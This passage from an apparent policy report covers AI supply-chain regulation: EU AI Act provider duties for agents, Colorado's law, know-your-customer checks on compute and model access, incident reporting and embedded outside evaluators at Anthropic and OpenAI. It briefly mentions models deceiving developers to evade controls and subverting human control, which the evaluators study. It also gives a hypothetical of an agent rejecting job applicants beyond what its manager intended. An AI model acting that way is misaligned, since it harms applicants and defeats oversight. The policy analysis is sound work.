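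The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission could therefore argue that a cheap modification had significantly changed a model, but it would have difficulty penalising a small company that had relied on the published figure. A rule that also counted deliberate removal of safeguards, or a large improvement on tests of dangerous skills, would match the risk more closely. But it would require more testing, which is presumably why the Commission preferred a number that companies can calculate.

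### Which company answers for an AI agent

Article 25 assumes that somebody decides what a system is for. But an AI agent can arrive at a high-risk use by itself while carrying out a broader task. Suppose the retailer buys an office agent. One company trained the model, another built the agent, and a third supplied a tool that lets the agent open the retailer's files. A manager tells the agent to clear the recruitment backlog. The agent finds the applications, scores them and sends rejections to the lowest-scoring third of applicants.

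The agent company would be the provider of a high-risk system if it had advertised the product for any office task without excluding hiring. If it had excluded hiring, the retailer might be the provider instead. But the retailer has not knowingly built a hiring tool, and the manager may have expected the agent only to arrange interviews. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. No company might count as the provider of a high-risk system, even though the applicants went through an automated selection.

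The companies that supplied the model and the file tool would not fill the gap, because they must make written agreements with the provider of a high-risk system, and here it is uncertain who that provider is. Reed and colleagues also observed that an agent may pick some of its tools while it works, so nobody can sign an agreement with every supplier in advance.

Schnurr asks the AI Office to clarify how responsibility divides between the agent's provider and the organisation in whose systems it acts, but does not propose a division. Responsibility could follow control over access. The retailer decides whether the agent may open applicants' files and send them messages, so it could take on the provider's duties when it grants both permissions together. The law could require the agent company to supply settings that block such combinations by default. Each company would then have a task it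 can perform. But small employers could become providers by accepting the wrong setting, a difficulty that also arises with staff who summarise CVs.

The duty of disclosure for agents is clearer. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's transparency guidelines of July 2026 require the provider to design an agent to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. It must do so by default wherever it is reasonably likely to deal with people. A rejected applicant would at least learn that the agent sent the message on the retailer's behalf, but not which supplier's component caused a mistake.

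### Single companies and chains of suppliers

The retailer could avoid many of these questions by buying a complete hiring product from one company that trained the model, built the tool and maintains both. That company could learn about its model's faults without an outside agreement, while a small software firm that combines other companies' components has to negotiate for the same information. The small firm may also have a different supervisor. Under the European Union's amendment, the AI Office generally supervises a system if the same corporate group developed both the system and its general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most others.

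Writing for CERRE, Schnurr argues that a numerical test for substantial modification should not favour one technical design over another, and that guidance should reflect how companies actually divide up the work and allow different ways of complying. The same reasoning supports rules that don't favour one way of organising the supply chain. Two hiring tools that carry the same risk to applicants should need the same evidence of safety, whether one company made them or five. If separate suppliers face more reassessments for equivalent changes, customers have a reason to buy from the few companies that can do all the work themselves, and the market for models is already concentrated.

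Separate suppliers may each lack information that another holds, a risk that a single company can more easily avoid. This is a good reason to treat them differently by requiring them to share that information. The case for neutrality is stronger for the standard that the finished product must meet. If that standard is the same for everyone, companies could agree among themselves who supplies which part of the evidence. Small firms have little power to negotiate such agreements, so the AI Office's voluntary contract terms may help only if large suppliers accept them.

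Schnurr's advice to keep routine changes outside the rules would benefit companies that constantly update their products, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the CERRE series in which the paper appeared. According to the paper, these companies are not responsible for its contents. The gaps shown by its hiring and hospital examples support the case for more guidance, regardless of who paid for the paper.

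### Colorado's two roles

Colorado divides responsibility between developers and deployers. In 2024 it became the first American state to enact a comprehensive AI law, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, but it replaced that law before the main duties had been tested. The governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

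The 2024 law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It also required deployers to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems. The new law drops these duties, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* explains. It applies instead to automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them.

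Developers also have to disclose less under the new law. The old law required them to give deployers summaries of the training data and information about known harmful uses, and to report known discrimination risks to deployers and the state attorney general within 90 days. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes narrower duties in the new law, covering matters such as a tool's intended uses and limitations, and a requirement to keep records for three years.

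Deployers must disclose the use of an automated tool to the people affected. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision can correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. Alston & Bird notes that the new law has no exception for small businesses that deploy these tools. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

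Colorado's approach is much cheaper for the retailer. It would have to tell applicants about the hiring tool and handle their requests for review, but writing a new prompt would not require it to complete a conformity assessment. But these rights mostly help people after a decision has gone against them. An applicant may be able to correct a wrong date in a CV, but is unlikely to discover that the model ranks a whole group of people too low. The old duty to report known discrimination risks would have given the retailer a better chance of finding out.

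Colorado does not let developers and deployers use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Goodwin expects that this and other changes may lead companies to keep some of the safety measures that the law no longer requires. The EU is less strict about contracts in one respect, because Article 25 lets a chatbot company use its terms of service to avoid the duty to help a customer that builds a hiring tool.

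## Oversight through cloud providers, model hosts and account checks

A regulator cannot watch every business that fine-tunes a model or writes a prompt for one, but it can regulate the few companies that all of them depend on and that can refuse to serve them. The usual tool is the know-your-customer check, which requires a company to verify who a customer is, and sometimes what they want the service for, before providing it. Banks have run such checks for decades, mainly to catch money laundering.

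*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government extend know-your-customer checks to companies that rent out computing power. The checks would apply only to customers using enough computing power to train the riskiest models, and the government would adjust that threshold over time. Computing is a natural place to begin because it is the most concentrated part of the supply chain, according to Cen and colleagues. But chip sellers, cloud providers, model developers and model-hosting websites each have different information about their customers.

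### Chip sales

The main checks on chip buyers come from export controls. The United States requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to certain countries, including China, and expects sellers to investigate who will use them. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls within the Commerce Department, issued guidance on chips that might train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that a seller must assess whether a customer based in China or another arms-embargoed country would use the chips to train AI, and must investigate further if so.

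According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the seller's checks include whether the buyer has a business record from before October 2022, where the money comes from and who ultimately owns the buyer. A company with no earlier record may be a shell set up to get round the controls. Sellers must also avoid "self-blinding", or deliberately not finding out, according to Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule*.

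These checks take place at the sale, and chips are easy to move afterwards. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The wide range shows how little anyone knows about where chips end up. In November 2026, BIS responded to the risk of diversion by also requiring licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Companies headquartered in the US are largely exempt there, but the seller must report the transactions.

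### Cloud computing

For years a company that could not buy controlled chips could rent them. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud providers to run know-your-customer checks. Before opening an account, a provider would have to establish whether the customer or any of its beneficial owners was foreign. A beneficial owner is anyone who substantially controls the customer or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and verify their identity. It would need written procedures for refusing, restricting or closing accounts when it could not verify a customer's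 identity. Foreign resellers of the service would have to run the same checks, and the provider would have to drop a reseller within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed its failings.

The proposal would also require providers to report, within 15 days, any transaction they knew could let a foreign person train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would include an estimate of the computing involved, the start and end dates, and a description of how the customer protected the model's weights. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a provider could not safely ignore obvious signs. The proposal left out the technical conditions that would determine which models counted, which the department intended to publish separately.

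Reporting a training run would not stop it. The Secretary of Commerce could ban or restrict accounts after finding reasonable grounds to believe that a foreign person or country was using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. Lawfare describes this power as forcing the provider to shut a customer down. Under the proposed text, providers would not have to act until 180 days after the decision, and a customer could finish a large training run in that time.

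Cloud companies objected to the cost and argued that skilled attackers would fool them with fake identities, as The Record reported. The trade group i2Coalition, in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own statements about the models they were training. That would make compliance much cheaper, but a customer with something to hide would sign a false statement. The proposed rule also exempted accounts whose customers and owners were all American, so it would have done nothing about a dangerous model trained by an American company.

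The department had not finalised the proposal by March 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. President Trump had by then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the training reports, though the identity checks also rested on an order from the end of his first term. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the 2023 order as imposing identity checks and calls it a "functional precedent". But without a final rule, no provider had to carry out the checks, so the episode offers no evidence about how well they work.

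### The 2026 rule on remote access

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a BIS rule on rented chips that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence.

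The rule defines a large amount as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. NVIDIA's H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A customer using slightly fewer for three months at 40% of peak speed could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under a quarter of the computing at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

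The rule counts facilities together if they share work as a unified whole, but counts unconnected ones separately, so a Chinese company might stay below the threshold at each of several data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies the same weakness in cloud checks generally. A customer turned away by one provider can split the work among several providers or countries, none of which sees the total. Providers' billing records cover most of what a regulator would want to know, and software can often tell AI training from other work, but researchers have not systematically tested that software against customers who disguise their work.

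The 2026 rule still regulates remote access through controls on hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule targets data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting BIS license remote access itself. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate, where a similar bill had died without a vote, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that it would let cloud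 providers tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse but not require them to.

All these measures concern foreign access to American computing, so they would help a regulator enforce safety rules only where an unsafe developer was also a foreign adversary. The 2024 proposal came closest to a general safety measure, because the government would have learned from its reports what a customer was training and how well the customer protected the resulting model.

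### Model access

A developer that offers its model through an API can check the people who use it as well as those who train on it. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that users are harder to check, because customers that train large models are usually big, identifiable companies that book long jobs, while customers of a finished model send vast numbers of small requests, many of them from other software.

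Developers therefore tend to check users more closely as the capability becomes more dangerous, mostly under their own policies. An email address and a payment card may be enough for an ordinary account, but in 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government-issued identity document from a member of an organisation before the organisation could use some of its advanced models.

Anthropic has separated its customers more sharply. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. In November, according to its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, it released one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

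This arrangement deals with requests whose wording doesn't reveal the sender's intent, which refusals handle badly. A request to find a flaw in software often looks the same whether it comes from the company that wrote the software or from a thief. Anthropic can judge the applicant as well as the request for Mythos, whereas Fable's safeguards have to rely on the request. Much of the risk then depends on the approval process, since an approved organisation may employ someone dishonest or lose control of its passwords.

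Determined customers can also get past identity checks by opening many accounts. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They did this for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a developer checking them one by one might have noticed nothing odd. Developers have to look for patterns across accounts, and ideally compare them with what other developers see. A bill in Congress would have a federal standards agency write guidance on such campaigns (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

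Most people who use a model are not the developer's customers. In the triage example, only the hospital can realistically check which nurse is logged in. A know-your-customer duty therefore covers only one link of the chain unless the law also requires each customer to check its own customers. The 2024 cloud proposal included such a requirement for foreign resellers. A similar duty for AI products would be easy for a hospital to meet, because it already controls its staff's accounts, but much harder for a small company whose public chatbot has a million anonymous visitors.

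### Model hosting

A model host such as Hugging Face can check what people upload as well as who they are. Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual material involving children, sexual content made without the consent of the person shown, and malware, among other things. The company scans uploads for code that could harm people who download them, and users can report models that break the rules. Hugging Face can remove a model, restrict access to it or mark it as unsuitable for some audiences. A model's owner can also ask users to identify themselves and agree to conditions before downloading it.

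Malware scanning suits automation because the malicious code is in the file itself. A model that will explain how to build a weapon may contain no suspicious code, so someone has to run it to find out. Hosts therefore act mostly on a model's stated purpose, its description or a complaint. This helps explain why Hugging Face had flagged so few of the models without safeguards that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counted. Also, the fact that a model's refusals have been removed is not by itself a reason to delete it.

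European law encourages this reactive approach. Under the Digital Services Act, hosting services must let people report illegal content and must give reasons when they remove something, but governments may not require them to monitor everything they store. The Act applies to illegal content, so it gives a host little guidance on a model that is dangerous but lawful.

Payment companies can put pressure on hosts too. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people after pressure from its payment processors. Users had often made sexual images with these models. Maiberg reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (404 Media, 2025) that within weeks volunteers had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban achieved little because another host was available, just as customers can move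 between cloud providers. Hosts could share digital fingerprints of removed files to catch exact copies, but compressing a model or training it a little further would change its fingerprint.

### China's duties for platforms and app stores

China puts duties on more of these intermediaries than the United States or the EU does. Its 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", which cover AI-generated text, images, audio and video, apply to companies that offer such services and to their technical suppliers. Services must verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone number or identity card, before letting them publish. App stores must check that an app has completed any required security assessment and registration. If an app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, warn its maker, suspend it or remove it.

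The *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, follow a piece of content from one company to the next. The AI service adds a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. A platform that distributes the file must then look for the hidden label. The platform's own notice depends on what it finds:

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
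|---|---|
| A hidden label | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares that AI made it | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but other signs of AI generation | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

App stores must ask whether an app generates content with AI and, if so, check its labelling documents. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. In December 2025, the regulator proposed requiring app stores to carry out similar checks on chatbots that imitate human companions.

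Unlike the American measures, this design has more than one check on labelling. If an AI service fails to label its output, the platform may still catch the omission, and the app store has a reason to ask about labelling before the service reaches the public. But the platform's check is weak against deliberate evasion, because someone can run an open-weight model privately, strip the metadata and post the result without declaring it. The platform can then rely only on its own detection software. This design also lets an AI service leave out the visible label at a user's request, if it explains the user's duties and keeps a record for at least six months.

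Intermediaries can also check for labels more easily than they can check for safety. A platform can see whether a label is present, but an app store cannot tell from a registration number whether a triage assistant gives sound advice. Identity checks on every user are a poor model for countries that protect anonymous speech, because the system that traces a fraudulent video to its maker can also trace a critic of the government.

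### Lessons from anti-money-laundering law

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls customer screening for AI computing "a natural extension of its success in finance", but the evidence from finance is less encouraging.

American banks must verify customers, monitor their transactions and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. They filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found that those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 reports. Among banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of the reports. If that rate held for all 19, there was about one follow-up for every 625 alerts. Banks have an interest in making the system look wasteful, and investigators also search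 old reports without contacting the bank, but most of the effort still went into examining innocent customers.

The 19 banks employed about 14,000 people on this work and spent about $2.4 billion a year. Compliance costs small banks more relative to their size. The US Government Accountability Office (2020) studied 11 banks and found that compliance made up about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing could likewise favour Amazon, Microsoft and Google over smaller rivals.

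The benefits of this spending are harder to measure. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost over a hundred times what governments recover from criminals. These figures probably understate what the rules achieve, because recovered money doesn't measure deterred crime, and nobody knows how much money criminals handle in total. But an experiment also suggests that the rules work poorly. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,000 emails to firms that set up companies. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, although international standards require it.

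Penalties can make companies take monitoring more seriously. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites the $1.3 billion penalty that the Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failures in its monitoring. But heavier fines can backfire, as Takáts (2011) showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. If a bank pays for every crime it misses and nothing for a false alarm, it will report anything remotely doubtful, and investigators will have trouble finding the important reports. The 2024 cloud proposal had the same imbalance. Providers that failed to report faced fines of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, but there was no penalty for reporting too much.

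Regulators are still adjusting the financial system after half a century. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Treasury's 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) describes proposals from the Treasury and the banking agencies to revise what banks' programmes must contain.

Computing rental should be easier to oversee than finance. Few customers rent enough computing to train a frontier model, so a high reporting threshold would produce few enough reports for officials to read. Overseeing access to models is more like overseeing banking, because a developer may have millions of accounts and most alerts would concern harmless people.

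In other respects AI is harder to oversee. Banks know from long experience the signs of laundering, such as a series of cash deposits just below the reporting limit. Nobody has a comparable list for dangerous training runs, and a responsible developer's run may look the same as a reckless one's. Criminals also need banks repeatedly, so an investigator who misses one transfer may catch the next, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights need never return to the host. A court can freeze laundered money months later, whereas a late report about a cyberattack or a biological weapon may arrive after the damage.

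Cloud providers have a conflict of interest that banks mostly lack. Google, Microsoft and Amazon build AI models, rent computers to competing AI companies, and have invested in some of those companies. A duty to ask customers about their training runs would give these firms details of their rivals' plans. It would also require them to report, and perhaps cut off, companies they partly own. Any such rule would need to bar compliance staff from sharing what they learn with the provider's own AI developers, and let customers appeal to the regulator if the provider refused them service.

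## Documentation, incident reports and outside inspection

Identity checks help against customers who mean harm, but most faults in a product like the triage assistant have other causes. Companies can fix these faults only if somebody notices them and tells the right supplier. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommends that upstream developers tell deployers what a model is for, and that deployers tell developers how they have refined it and what effects it has had.

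### One fault from the hospital to the regulator

Suppose the upstream developer updates its general-purpose model in March. The triage assistant then starts to underestimate the urgency of older patients who have an infection but no fever. In May one of them dies of sepsis after waiting four hours. A senior nurse goes back through the records and finds several similar cases.

The EU's AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so from December 2027 a hospital in this position would have to report what the nurse found. It would have to tell the provider immediately, here the medical-software company, and then the importer or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which polices product safety. The hospital would also have to keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the nurse makes the connection within that time, the software company can see what the assistant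 received and suggested.

The software company has to find out whether its own fine-tuning or the upstream model caused the fault. If it can still run the version from before March, it can put the same notes through both versions and compare the answers. It must correct the product and warn the other hospitals that use it. Until it has informed the authority, it may not change the system in a way that could hide the cause.

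The Act does not as clearly require the software company to tell the upstream developer, though the company will usually want a fix. If it reports the fault, the developer can check whether the March update also affected other companies' medical products, which neither the hospital nor the software company could do. The developer can then warn its direct customers, but perhaps not companies that use the model through a cloud host or have downloaded its weights.

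The national authority must report serious incidents to the European Commission. If two countries report similar deaths involving different products, officials could discover that both products use the same model, but only if the reports name it.

### Documents and version records

The AI Act specifies what a provider of a general-purpose model must tell companies that build on it. This includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence, the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The Act exempts free open-source models from this duty unless they pose systemic risk. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also undertake to answer a customer's request for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

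These documents help a software company choose a model and connect it to a product. They are less useful for diagnosing the March fault, because a customer needs to know what changed, but the documents mostly describe the model in general.

Version records fill part of that gap. Upstream developers often offer a model under a dated name, which always refers to the same version, and a general name, which refers to the newest. A software company that uses the general name may not know which version answered a nurse on a given day in May. A dated name identifies only the model, and a new system prompt or filter can also change the answers. To trace the fault reliably, the company would need a dated record of the upstream model, its own fine-tuned version, every system prompt it can see, and the host.

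Ordinary software has a similar record, called a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. Since 2023, makers of internet-connected medical devices in the United States have had to give one to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they apply for approval. For the EU's public register of high-risk systems, the Act requires providers to enter details such as the product's name, purpose and instructions, but not the general-purpose model it is built on. An official who learned that a model was faulty could not use the register to find every product built on it. Adding the model to the register would take little work, since providers should already know which one they use.

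### What companies must report, and when

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The EU has one set of reporting deadlines for high-risk systems and another, in the code of practice, for models with systemic risk.

| Rule | Who reports | Incident | Deadline |
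|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| | | Death | 10 days |
| | | Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| EU code of practice, systemic-risk models | Model provider | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
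| | | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| | | Death | 10 days |
| | | Other serious harm | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| | | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

These deadlines are the latest allowed, and the EU generally expects companies to report sooner if they can. If the triage assistant is also a medical device, the company reports the death under the EU's device rules, which have similar deadlines, and uses the AI Act's procedure only for breaches of fundamental rights.

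A Californian report needs to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description in plain language, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Reports under the EU code cover more, including the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and a root cause analysis. Under the code, developers must also send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

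The two laws also differ in what counts as a reportable incident. SB 53 covers theft of model weights or loss of control if either causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The death in the emergency department would almost certainly fall outside the law. So would 60 deaths from the same fault, one in each of 60 hospitals, unless officials treated them as a single incident.

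Nobody can yet judge from official figures how well either system works. SB 53 keeps individual reports out of public records, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymous annual summaries until January 2027. The EU's duty for high-risk systems has not begun in practice. Medical devices offer a discouraging precedent. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that fewer than 1% of the device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that hospitals were less likely to report the more serious ones. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries.

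### Faults that a deployer cannot recognise

The deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident. If the nurse had thought that the patient died because the department was busy, no deadline would have started. This mistake is likely because sepsis is also hard to recognise without software, and a wrong suggestion looks much like a right one.

A single hospital could easily miss the fault. Suppose it treats 300 sepsis patients a year, and the assistant underrates 30 of them (10%) before the update and 36 (12%) after it. Chance alone makes the yearly count vary by about 5 in either direction, so the hospital couldn't tell whether the update caused the six extra cases. Across 50 such hospitals, the count would rise from 1,500 to 1,800, while chance variation would be only about 37. A company that collected results from all 50 could hardly miss the change.

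The hospitals would first have to record how ill each patient turned out to be and share those outcomes with the software company. A duty to report only serious incidents would miss most of these outcomes, because most patients recover even when the software underrates their illness. Regular reports would include them and could also reveal faults that never led to a death. If hospitals share nothing with suppliers, no company in the chain will have enough cases to see the pattern.

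The upstream developer can help detect changes without relying on the nurse to notice them. It can run a fixed set of medical cases through each new version before release and publish how the results differ from the previous version's. The medical-software company can do the same with its own triage notes.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Sometimes an employee recognises a fault and the company decides not to report it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, who can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting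 channel, give monthly updates to each person who reports a concern, and brief their directors every quarter.

This narrow protection doesn't cover an engineer in another department who finds the evidence by chance, or anyone at the medical-software company or the hospital, although California's general whistleblower law may protect some of them. The EU's whistleblower directive, which now covers breaches of the AI Act, is better suited to a supply chain because it protects contractors and suppliers' workers as well as a company's own employees. The AI Office opened a confidential channel for such reports in November 2025. Someone who suspects a fault but knows of no breach of law is in a weaker position, and it might be hard to name a rule that anyone broke in the case of the March update.

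### Inspectors inside the developers

Outside inspectors can look for problems before a company recognises or admits them. Until recently they mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or undermine their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can cause serious harm while its developer is still using it internally. It points out that tests of the finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, and testing the model alone will not reveal them.

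In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that this access began in October with a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

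| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they may see | Internal tools and systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Selected models, training data, tests and monitoring records, depending on the project |
| Whom they may talk to | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them as colleagues | Apollo Research can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved |
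| Who can redact | Anthropic, in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information |
| Who can delay publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can request a delay |
| What they may say about the limits | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo Research and Transluce can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six METR staff equipment and workspace in its offices. Anthropic can redact customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, among other things, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the terms.

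The agreements at OpenAI are narrower. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months there examining whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would detect such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than inspection.

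Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the individuals and decides on any request for more access, and Transluce says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models, which are at the stage of development that Apollo Research considers most neglected. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see them.

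Mowshowitz explains that Apollo Research cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help inspectors find what they would otherwise miss. She added that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

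### What the inspectors have been able to publish

METR's work at Anthropic has already revealed something the public would probably not have learned otherwise. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

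Inspectors can tell the public their conclusions, but often not the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published three weeks after the October announcement. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, a much wider right than the one in the table, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose this and list the main kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

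When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the unredacted report, Anthropic refused. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter on 4 December that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger that METR was assessing. But it doesn't explain why no public authority should see the evidence in confidence. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank supervisors, who routinely read confidential records, and a bank cannot choose what to withhold from them.

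Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the industry to act as a check, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Money is less of a problem, because Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according to the Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026). METR has since contradicted Anthropic in public, which suggests that it is independent enough to be useful. Gyges's point about authority still stands, because METR can publish criticism but cannot require Anthropic to change anything.

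### Six companies and a December deadline

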